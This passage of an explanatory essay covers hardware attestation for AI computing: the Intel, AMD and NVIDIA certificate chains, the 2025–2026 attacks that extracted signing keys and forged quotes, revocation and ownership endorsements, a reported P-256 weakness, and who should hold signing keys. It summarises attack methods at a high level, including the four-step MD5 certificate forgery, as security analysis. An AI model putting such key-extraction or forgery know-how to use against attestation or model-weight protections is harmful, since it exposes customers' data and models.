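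AMD's chain is shorter. A security processor inside the chip derives a key from the chip's secret and firmware versions, and uses that key to sign reports directly. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware versions.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA certifies an identity key stored in each GPU's fuses. The GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the upper certificates, including the root, but the verifier discards that root and uses its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier then uses NVIDIA's online service to check that each certificate is still valid, and compares the attestation report's 64 measurement records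 with lists of expected values that NVIDIA has signed.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key that the maker certifies | Provisioning key, tied to the chip and its firmware version | Chip key, tied to the chip and its firmware versions | Identity key, tied to the chip |
| Key that signs the report | A separate key, created by Intel's software on the machine | The chip key itself | A separate key, derived from a fused secret and the firmware |
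| After a firmware update | New provisioning key and certificate | New chip key and certificate | New attestation key under the same identity |

A GPU's attestation report can't establish that the whole system is trustworthy. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs on groups of servers, a GPU can use its confidential mode only with a suitable processor beside it, and that processor is the trust anchor for both. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), software inside the protected virtual machine embeds the GPU's report in a free field of the Intel quote, so Intel's signature covers both. This stops a cloud company from pairing a genuine quote with another machine's GPU report, but only if nobody can forge the Intel quote.

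### What depends on a genuine quote

Private inference is the most obvious use of compute attestation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), when the processor and GPU are both in confidential mode, the hardware protects prompts, generated text and model weights on both chips and on the links between them. If a firm accepts a forged quote, it sends its documents to a machine whose owner can read them. The damage is limited to what the firm sends before someone discovers the forgery.

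If a laboratory releases its secret weights only to machines that pass attestation, one forged quote can be enough for a thief to get the whole model. Revoking the chip afterwards won't get the weights back.

Attestation could also help show how a developer trained a model, which would interest customers, reviewers and regulators. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes signed evidence about the properties of large generative models, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100. Its threat model includes an attacker who tries to learn the key that signs attestation quotes, but assumes the processor works as Intel describes.

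*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead uses software to record each update to a model in a signed chain and replay a random sample to check that the trainer followed the declared procedure. In a simplified version where each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that none of 300 undeclared updates would be replayed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The method slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

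However, the trainer owns the computer that does the recording, so the practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program to sign the records and assumes that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. A secure processor could sign them instead, but the trainer has physical access to the chip and the most to gain from extracting its key, which could then be used to sign an invented history.

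### Three attacks in 2025

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected data |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A signing key and forged quotes for SGX, Intel's older technology |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel signing keys, forged SGX and TDX quotes, and data from AMD's protected machines |

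All three attacks require physical access to the server to install a device on its memory connection. The Belgian university KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which it developed with the University of Birmingham, at the end of September 2025, when WireTap also became public. WireTap used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and obtained the secret value from which the network derives its keys.

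TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the problem to newer servers. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They used it to extract a provisioning key from an Intel machine with the status UpToDate, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and mentions a forged quote with nonsensical measurements that still earned Intel's highest status. A verifier with proper reference values would have rejected those measurements, but a serious attacker would have copied the expected values.

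The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without any TEE protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from the GPU. This worked because the forged Intel evidence no longer tied the GPU's report to the right machine. The researchers warned that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections" (The Hacker News, 2025).

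AMD's chips did somewhat better than Intel's, where one extracted key let an attacker forge any quote. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. That is serious for the program's owner, but they don't claim in their summary to have extracted AMD's own chip key.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in the chips' design. Older enclaves in personal computers varied the encrypted form of data each time they stored it, but supported at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte at reasonable speed, Intel dropped this variation for servers, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Intel told the researchers it could not change the encryption engine with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a real fix needs different hardware, which would not protect chips that customers already own.

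### Are physical attacks the customer's problem?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6, and repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that they are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

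Both companies had published this limit before the attacks. But a TEE is supposed to protect customers from the company that runs the machine, whose staff can physically access it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that TEEs still protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical attack would require the kind of anti-tamper protection found in hardware security modules.

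Stubbs is right that a TEE remains useful, but the objection is stronger where the customer has no reason to trust the machine's owner. Google's data centres have armed guards and several layers of access control. A technician there would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and get the results out, and colleagues might notice. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Both accounts can be true, because people may see an attack that leaves no evidence in the computer.

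Some networks instead rent computing power from strangers, who may keep the server at home and have as much time as they need to attack it. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks use TEEs to avoid trusting operators, but the chip makers assume the operator provides physical security. A law firm has a reasonable defence against this attack if it rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre, but almost none if it uses a machine from an unknown owner.

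### New attacks in 2026

Attacks published in 2026 weakened the argument that guards are enough. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to use software alone to extract the root secret behind the chip key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the key for each firmware version from that secret. Anyone with the secret can compute the key for a repaired version and sign reports that appear to come from an updated chip. An update may protect other machines, but it can't restore trust in a chip whose secret is already known.

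In September, researchers disclosed Mior, another software attack on AMD chips. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that a malicious hypervisor, the program that runs a cloud company's virtual machines, can use it to read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The attack gets the genuine chip to produce a false report, so the attacker doesn't need the chip's key, and revoking keys wouldn't fix the cause. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Skyfall, a further attack that exposes data in the same kind of virtual machine.

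Physical attacks improved too. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap device that an attacker can install on a DDR5 server in minutes. Unlike the equipment for TEE.fail, it works without slowing the memory, so it is harder to notice. It interferes with protected machines on both Intel and AMD, and on Intel's TDX it can also forge attestation. This attack works because the memory encryption does not verify that data is current. A redesign that varied the encrypted form of the data would therefore also have to prevent the reuse of old data.

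A weakness in how attestation evidence is tied to a connection could make a single compromised machine more dangerous. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client can check a legitimate server's evidence and still encrypt its data to a compromised server, because the evidence identifies the software but not the server's location. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

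### A forged quote has no obvious victim

A quote signed with an extracted key passes every check, so detecting the forgery requires information from outside the quote. A website's owner can look for certificates it didn't order, but a quote identifies a chip, and the chip's owner may be the person who extracted the key. Intel knows which chips it made, but not what each one is running. The law firm sees only the quotes it receives. A public log would therefore help less than it does on the web, because even if customers refused unlogged quotes, nobody could tell which entries were false.

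A service that checks quotes for many customers might catch a careless key thief by noticing one chip active in two countries, or one chip apparently doing the work of fifty. It would have to keep records of who used which machine, which some customers would not want. A thief who switched off the real server and forged quotes only for selected victims would probably still escape detection.

### Revoking, renewing and locating chips

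Once somebody suspects a quote, the chip is easy to identify because the thief has to present the certificate that belongs to the stolen key. The maker can revoke that certificate, and an honest owner loses at most one machine. The verifier must refuse a quote whenever it can't get up-to-date revocation information, because under a soft-fail policy like the browsers', the thief could get the quote accepted by blocking the query.

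When a firmware flaw affects a whole product line, Intel or AMD can publish a new version. The chips derive new keys from it, the maker certifies them, and verifiers stop accepting the old version after a deadline. This replaces millions of keys without removing the maker's root, which customers can't do without, just as websites couldn't do without Symantec. But a short deadline cuts off honest customers who haven't updated, and a long one leaves vulnerable machines trusted. Some Intel machines kept a trusted status for months after flaws were disclosed in 2022.

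Renewal is much less useful against physical attacks, because anyone who still has access to the server can extract the new key in the same way. Most of the responses to TEE.fail have therefore tried to establish where a chip is and who controls it:

- **Allowlists.** A network accepts only chips or operators it has approved in advance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them.
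- **A signature from the cloud company.** Microsoft's Azure provides certificates showing that a machine runs in its cloud. When the post appeared, Google had no equivalent for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, so firmware from Google's public files would produce the same evidence in somebody's basement.
- **A second chip.** *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the quote to evidence from a security chip on the same machine, which the cloud company has certified.
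- **Outside witnesses.** An alliance also called Proof of Cloud has people verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. This doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but checking machines individually is slow.

Intel has also specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identifier of each machine it controls. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so endorsements for the old one stop working. Resetting would therefore be a good way to recover from a brief intrusion. The tools had not shipped when the post appeared, and its author knew of no equivalent for AMD. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations issue endorsements that would work across different makers' chips.

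A reader of the Ritual engineer's post asked whether this meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon after all. The engineer replied that the attacks require physical possession of the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows the attacker doesn't have it. This is a fair answer where the attacker is an outside thief, but it restores some of the trust in the cloud company that TEEs were meant to remove. A government with power over the company could also demand its help. The engineer speculates that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they sell. If so, a government might be able to forge a quote without access to the server.

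Using several operators makes false results easier to detect but confidential data harder to protect. One honest company is enough to reveal a false result when three companies repeat part of a training run, but any company that receives the law firm's documents can leak them.

### A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a cloud company has 10,000 protected servers that together answer two million private requests a day, or 200 each. On 1 March a technician extracts the key from server 4,817 and takes it home.

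The stolen key also works on an unprotected computer elsewhere, so the technician could expose more than the 0.01% of traffic that reaches server 4,817. If the technician can redirect 5% of the company's traffic to such a computer, the theft exposes 100,000 requests a day, and customers see a valid quote each time. This puts customers of the other 9,999 servers at risk too, even though those servers are untouched.

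How much the customers' precautions help depends on where the key came from. Customers who accept any genuine chip could also be deceived by a key extracted from a second-hand server that the company never owned. An allowlist of the company's 10,000 chips would block that key, but it would not stop this technician, because server 4,817 is on the list. An ownership endorsement has the same weakness until the company resets the server. Requiring fresh evidence from a second chip would be harder to get around, because the thief would also need that chip to produce it.

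On 20 March the company compares quotes that some customers have kept with its own records and finds that server 4,817 appears in far more sessions than it could have handled. By then the thief has read up to 1.9 million requests. The company asks the maker to revoke the chip, which reduces the company's capacity by 0.01%. Customers whose verifiers download the revocation list once a week may keep trusting the key until 27 March.

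Now suppose the company learns that a technician extracted a key but doesn't know which server it came from. It has to treat all 10,000 servers as suspect. If it can reset 500 a night without disrupting customers, the work takes 20 nights. Resetting them helps only if the technician no longer has access and the new keys don't depend on a secret the technician already has.

Large fleets make such a theft more likely. If each server had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among 10,000 servers would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A laboratory that releases its weights to any server in the fleet should plan for at least one stolen key.

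### Android's leaked keys

People have been extracting signing keys from Android phones for years. A phone's secure hardware can sign a statement that the phone is running unmodified system software, and banking apps can refuse to run without one. Phone makers originally copied the signing key into each phone at the factory. Google had them use the same key for a large batch of phones, typically at least 100,000, so that apps couldn't use it to track people.

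Some of these keys leaked, and people who modify their phones share them online to make a modified phone look untouched. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a key shared by 100,000 phones affects every honest owner in the batch, whereas revoking an Intel or AMD chip key affects one machine. Google could find many of the leaked keys because hobbyists posted them, but a spy with a server's key would keep it secret.

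Google then moved to remote provisioning, which became optional with Android 12 and mandatory for phones that launched with Android 13. Each phone creates its own key in secure hardware, and the factory passes only the public half to Google. Once online, the phone uses this key to request short-lived certificates for its attestation keys. Different apps see different attestation keys, so they can't easily use the keys to track someone. The factory no longer holds private keys that could leak, and Google can cut off a single phone by refusing to renew its certificates.

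Similar short-lived certificates for AI chips would let a maker require a firmware repair before each renewal, and a chip that requested certificates from two places would attract attention. They wouldn't stop a thief who had extracted the chip's identity key, since the thief could request renewals too. The service that issues the certificates would also have to stay available, as with agents' short-lived tokens. Old devices are another difficulty, since many Android phones with factory keys are still in use, and an app that accepts them also accepts any leaked key that Google hasn't yet found.

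### What Apple's public log can show

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release of the server software in an append-only public log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose reported software is in the log. Apple also publishes the software and lets researchers run it on a Mac.

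This makes a secret version of the software hard to use. Suppose a government ordered Apple to build a release that copied one person's requests. Apple would have to log the release, where researchers could examine it, or that person's phone would refuse to use a server running it. The log therefore comes close to meeting the three conditions that make public logs work for web certificates. Recognising a bad release is the hard part, because researchers have to find a flaw in a large amount of software, and Apple publishes the source code for only some of it.

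The evidence that a server is running the software it reports comes from a key in the server's hardware, not from the log. A thief who extracted the key could report the measurements of a legitimate release while running something else, and every entry in the log would still be correct. Outsiders also have to trust Apple for most of the rest of the system, because Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks it.

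Apple has tried to reduce the hardware risk in other ways. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, checks it again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address, and Apple's system chooses servers without knowing who is asking. Someone who stole one server's key could read the requests sent to that server, but would struggle to pick out a particular person's.

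## The December 2026 warnings: a weakness under many roots at once

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. No official statement has named the algorithm, but many specialists suspect the elliptic curve P-256. The next day Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys on that curve from 15 March 2027. The earlier failures each exposed the keys of one company or one kind of chip. A practical attack on P-256 would expose every key on the curve, including Intel's attestation keys and some of Sigstore's. It would also leave no hacked server or stolen device to find afterwards.

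### What governments and companies have disclosed

The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. It warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed the advice the same day.

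British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with critical systems should finish their most important changes by the start of 2031.

The American timetable lasted only a few weeks. NIST had published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported federal milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, with the old algorithms disallowed after 2035. On 3 December, NIST (2026) issued a short statement on the new research. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST promised a more aggressive timetable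 but named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

Anthropic (2026) published the fullest account jointly with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The companies are keeping their methods secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

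Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story of 6 December, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Soghoian objects that foreign companies will do the work instead. Secrecy may still gain some time, but nobody outside the small group who know the details can judge how much.

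### Why P-256 is the main suspect

The NSA's technical advisory tells operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, examines the advisory's choice of examples in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and EdDSA, a family of signatures whose most common member, Ed25519, uses a different 256-bit curve. The examples do not include RSA, and the advisory accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for roots, and even 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it.

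Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The attack presumably runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA did not mention a major advance in quantum computing.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was more cautious. The NSA had recommended P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in earlier guidance, so its list might look the same even if nobody had found a weakness.

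The exception for 2,048-bit RSA is harder to explain that way. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that P-256 is as strong as 3,072-bit RSA by the usual estimates, so it should be stronger than the RSA keys the NSA still tolerates. Perhaps the agency knows of a new attack on P-256, or perhaps it knows of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384, in which case P-256 would need no exception.

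Chrome then decided to reject CA keys on P-256 but keep accepting 2,048-bit RSA keys, which strengthened Valsorda's case. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) accepts that the new rule supports Valsorda's reading. It also cites Mozilla's description of a significant advance against at least one widely used public-key system, but adds that nobody has said what the advance is.

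Schneier (2026) reports in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* hearing from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but warns that cryptographers call an algorithm broken as soon as it is weaker than expected. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company was briefed, gave the broader advice to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

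The case against P-256 is strong but circumstantial. Several of these commentators rely on Valsorda's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chrome's decision and Schneier's source are better evidence. The case against Ed25519 is weaker because the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, and that alone could explain why it flagged EdDSA.

### How weak is "weaker"?

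The best published attack on a sound 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. An attacker with 100,000 machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would need about 100 trillion years to find one private key. If a new method reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machines would need about 140 days.

These figures are invented, and the real cost is secret. They show how an attack could be possible for a few governments or large companies but no one else. Valsorda suggests that the official phrase "immediate and widespread" may hide such a case, where the threat is immediate but not yet widespread.

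An attacker who could break only two or three keys a year would probably target CAs, because a CA's key lets them impersonate any website rather than just one. This may be why Chrome's deadline applies to CA keys but not, for now, to websites' own keys. CA keys also last for years, while a site that changed its key every 47 days would have discarded the old one long before a 140-day computation finished.

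### Replacing CA keys in 102 days

Hurst counted 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys among those that Chrome trusts for websites. They belong to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's root program. About 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on one of them by Hurst's count, and about 25% by Google's.

Google's own CA accounts for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, explains that it chose P-256 because the signatures are small and quick to check. Specialists expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 together, so P-384 seemed to slow connections without adding protection. Let's Encrypt used P-384 for its elliptic-curve intermediates and has nothing to replace. Google has therefore given itself most of the work, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously.

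The deadline is 102 days after the announcement, whereas removing Symantec took 19 months. Customers don't have to find a new CA this time, and certificates now expire much sooner. A 90-day certificate issued before 15 December will expire before the deadline, and its replacement can come from a CA with a different key. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire in time. Those valid for the maximum of 200 days need to be replaced early if they were issued after late August.

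The work for CAs is more urgent. Garrett estimated on 4 December that CAs had until about the end of the following week to switch, because many certificates issued after that would still be valid in March. SSL.com already had 48 elliptic-curve intermediates on larger curves, while all nine of Google's were on P-256.

Chrome will reject every affected chain, whatever its date, because it can't use a cutoff date as it did with Entrust. That method relied on timestamps from public logs, and many logs also sign with P-256. An attacker who could compute a CA's key could probably compute a log's key too, and backdate a new certificate.

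Google has announced a deadline for CA keys but not for log keys, so someone who had stolen a CA's RSA key could still forge log signatures to hide false certificates from the public. Merkle Tree Certificates with post-quantum signatures would prevent this.

Other software will be slower to change, as it was after the eMudhra compromise. Hurst stresses that adding a new root does not protect anyone who still trusts the old one.

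### The algorithms under AI trust roots

AI systems depend on several algorithms. The table lists those each system was built with, though some suppliers may already be replacing them.

| System | Signature algorithms | What a change of algorithm requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel SGX and TDX | P-256, from Intel's root down to the attestation key | New software on each machine, new certificates and updated verifiers |
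| AMD SEV-SNP | P-384 for the chip's key, 4,096-bit RSA for the CA keys above it | New firmware, new certificates and updated verifiers |
| NVIDIA GPUs | P-384 | New hardware for the identity key, which is in the chip's fuses |
| Sigstore | P-384 for Fulcio, P-256 for the root key holders and the first Rekor, Ed25519 for the second Rekor | New keys, sent out through TUF |
| Web Bot Auth | Usually Ed25519 | A new key in the operator's directory, and websites that support the new algorithm |
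| TPMs, the security chips in many computers | 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 on most chips more than a couple of years old | Usually a new chip |

If the suspicion about P-256 is right, Intel has the most to lose. Its root public key is in every verifier, and its root certificate is valid until the end of 2049. An attacker who computed the matching private key could certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign quotes for it. The TEE.fail attack required physical access to a server, and Intel could revoke the chip whose key was extracted. But someone with the root private key could invent a new chip after each revocation, or sign a false table of firmware versions or a false revocation list.

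AMD's and NVIDIA's chains would remain sound under the same assumption. But a forged Intel quote would break the link between an NVIDIA GPU and the processor beside it, no matter how strong the GPU's own signature is.

Having five root key holders protects Sigstore well against theft, since a thief would have to rob three people in different countries. It helps much less against a mathematical attack when all five keys use the same algorithm, since the attacker could get three keys by running the same computation three times.

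### Changing an algorithm that is already in use

Web Bot Auth is the easiest to change. An operator can publish a new key in minutes, and the underlying standard for signed requests already supports P-384 and RSA. The agent sends a signature with every request, and post-quantum signatures are much larger. An Ed25519 signature takes 88 characters in a web request, and an ML-DSA-44 signature would take 3,228.

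Sigstore's key holders can create new keys with another algorithm and sign a new root file, which up-to-date software will accept. But a program that starts from an old root file will accept any successor signed with the old keys. If an attacker can forge those signatures, the program can't distinguish the genuine successor from a false one, and its owner has to get the new root by some other safe route, such as a fresh installation.

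Intel has a similar difficulty with chips already in use. New software could derive a P-384 key from the secret in a processor's fuses, and Intel would then have to certify that key. But the chip can't use its old key to authenticate the new one if attackers can already forge the old key's signatures. If Intel has kept copies of the chips' secrets, as the engineer at Ritual suspects, it could compute the new public keys itself. Otherwise it needs to finish certifying the new keys before forgery becomes practical.

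A processor checks its first firmware against a public key, or the hash of one, that the maker usually fixed in the silicon, where no update can change it. If the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can sign firmware that the chip will accept, and that firmware can falsify reports about everything that runs above it. The NSA therefore tells buyers to insist on quantum-resistant firmware signatures and to plan for replacing hardware. Hurst suggests that before buyers commit to a product, they ask the vendor to demonstrate how the device changes the algorithm that checks its firmware.

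Replacing a chip is not always worth the money. Garrett estimates that extracting a device key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If computing a P-256 key costs more than that, an attacker would do better to take the chip apart, and a weak key in a TPM would still be safer than a strong one on a disk. Garrett can't tell which attack is cheaper because nobody has published the cost of computing a key. This is one practical harm of the secrecy, since owners need that figure to decide what to replace first.

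### What an old signature is worth

Suppose the AI laboratory in the earlier example signed its medical model with P-256 in April 2026, and forgery becomes practical in 2028. A hospital that checks the signature in 2029 learns almost nothing, because it can't distinguish the genuine signature from one an attacker forged the day before.

The hospital can still trust the model if it has other evidence of the date. A trusted timestamp over the signature is enough if the timestamp authority used an algorithm that is still secure. The hospital's own old list of file hashes also works, because an attack on elliptic curves does not help anyone find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A file that matches the list is therefore the same file. For the same reason, a copy of a log's root hash that several organisations saved in 2026 still proves what the log contained, even if anyone can forge the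 log's signature.

The laboratory can prepare with little effort by signing the same list of hashes again with a stronger algorithm, but it has to do this while it can still tell its genuine releases from forgeries. It can't re-sign a model on behalf of someone who has left or a company that has closed, so people who rely on such models need to record their hashes now.

Most attestation quotes matter for only a few minutes, so it is no problem that they lose their value in 2028. But years later, a regulator may still want to examine signed records of how a developer trained a model. If a P-256 key signed those records and no independent party stored their hashes, the developer could later replace them with a more flattering version.

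After an upgrade, a customer can reject forged signatures but can't protect encrypted traffic that someone has already recorded. If a law firm sends documents to a protected machine today over a connection whose key exchange uses a 256-bit curve, someone who recorded the traffic may be able to read them later, even if the attestation was genuine.

### MD5: eight years from warning to attack

A signature algorithm used on the web has been broken before. CAs once used the hash function MD5 when signing certificates. In 2004, Chinese researchers led by Wang Xiaoyun published pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash. Because a CA signs the hash, a signature on one input in such a pair is also valid for the other. Some CAs kept using MD5 after these results were published.

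In December 2008 a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens showed how to exploit this:

1. They predicted the serial number and dates that a CA called RapidSSL would put in its next certificate. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence.
2. On a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, they computed two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website, and the other marked its owner as a CA.
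3. They ordered the ordinary certificate at the right moment, and RapidSSL signed it.
4. They copied the signature to the other certificate, which browsers then accepted as a genuine intermediate.

The team backdated its false certificate to 2004 so that it would be expired and useless to a thief. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing with MD5 within a day.

Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service for Windows servers that still issued certificates signed with MD5, and Windows accepted these certificates as proof that Microsoft had published a program. The makers of Flame, spying software discovered in the Middle East in 2012, used an MD5 collision to obtain such a certificate. An infected computer could then pose as Microsoft's update service and install Flame on other machines on the same network. Microsoft blocked three of its own CA certificates on 3 June 2012, eight years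 after the first published collisions.

Stevens found that Flame's makers had used a collision method different from the published ones. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Soghoian now asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies found. The public cannot answer that, but Flame shows that a state can use a mathematical attack for years while civilian users rely on the published research.

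A practical attack on P-256 would be worse than the one on MD5 in one respect. A collision works only if the CA signs something the attacker has prepared, so a CA such as RapidSSL could end its exposure to new collisions by no longer signing with MD5. An attacker who can compute private keys doesn't need the CA to sign anything. Even if the owners of P-256 roots replaced their keys, every device that still trusted the old ones would remain exposed until somebody updated or discarded it.

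## Who should hold the keys: five arrangements compared

There are at least five ways to hold the signing keys that AI systems depend on. A maker can sign for its own products. Many issuers can sign, while someone else maintains the list of those to be trusted. A state or an international body can sign. Several people or organisations can share control so that none can sign alone. Or an authority can sign with software that outsiders can check.

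| Arrangement | Who could misuse the key | Who would notice | Who could replace the key, and at what cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker signs for itself | The maker, a thief, or a government with power over the maker | Possibly nobody outside the company | Only the maker. Owners of chips may need new hardware |
| Many issuers under a trust list | Any issuer on the list, or an intruder at one | The owner of the forged name, if there is a public log | The list's maintainer drops the issuer, and its customers go elsewhere |
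| State or international body | The body, or a state that controls it | Other member states, if they can inspect | The members, after negotiation, if the devices accept a new key |
| Several holders | Enough holders acting together | The other holders, if every signature is on record | The remaining holders, but every user's software needs the new key |
| Attested authority | Anyone who can forge a chip's evidence or get bad code approved | Anyone who checks the evidence and the log | The operator, perhaps on another maker's chips |

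Many real systems are mixtures. Sigstore, for instance, issues certificates from a single authority but splits control of its root among five people.

### The maker signs for itself

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys in their own chips, and NVIDIA also signs its own models. Apple now does something similar for photographs. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers then develop the picture under Apple's signature. Apple uses this system instead of C2PA, the industry standard that Nikon and Sony use to record where a photo came from.

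The companies have a good argument for signing alone. Only the maker knows which devices it built, so any other signer would mostly repeat what the maker said. An extra signer with full powers would also give thieves another target.

A maker that vouches for itself leaves outsiders with little influence. Developers who discussed Apple's design asked what the signature proves if someone photographs a screen, and pointed out that the design's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. An essay in Codecraft Papers makes a related complaint about a company that runs an online service, the service's CA and a browser's root program. When that company changed algorithms, it set the schedule and everyone else had to adapt.

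The usual argument for trusting makers with the keys, that they have a reputation to lose and unhappy customers can buy from a competitor, is fairly convincing for phone cameras but much less so for a data centre full of processors, which customers can't replace quickly. Chip makers also sign firmware, so they can change what a chip does after they have sold it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) warns that someone who stole the firmware key, or one employee willing to help, could make modified firmware look legitimate.

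### Many issuers under a trust list

Browsers work this way, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is building a comparable system for media. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a picture, and a checking program accepts the record if the signer's certificate traces back to a CA on C2PA's list. Any organisation that runs a CA can join the list if it follows the coalition's certificate policy, according to C2PA (2025).

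The system is young. C2PA froze its earlier, unofficial list only on 1 January 2026, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* shows that the public Verify website was still using it after that date. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that C2PA at first let participants declare for themselves that they met the requirements, to get the programme running quickly. C2PA's list is also less independent than a browser's. Sony sells cameras that sign photos and, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, co-chairs C2PA.

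Nikon gave the system an early test. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released software that let its Z6III camera sign pictures. About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes:

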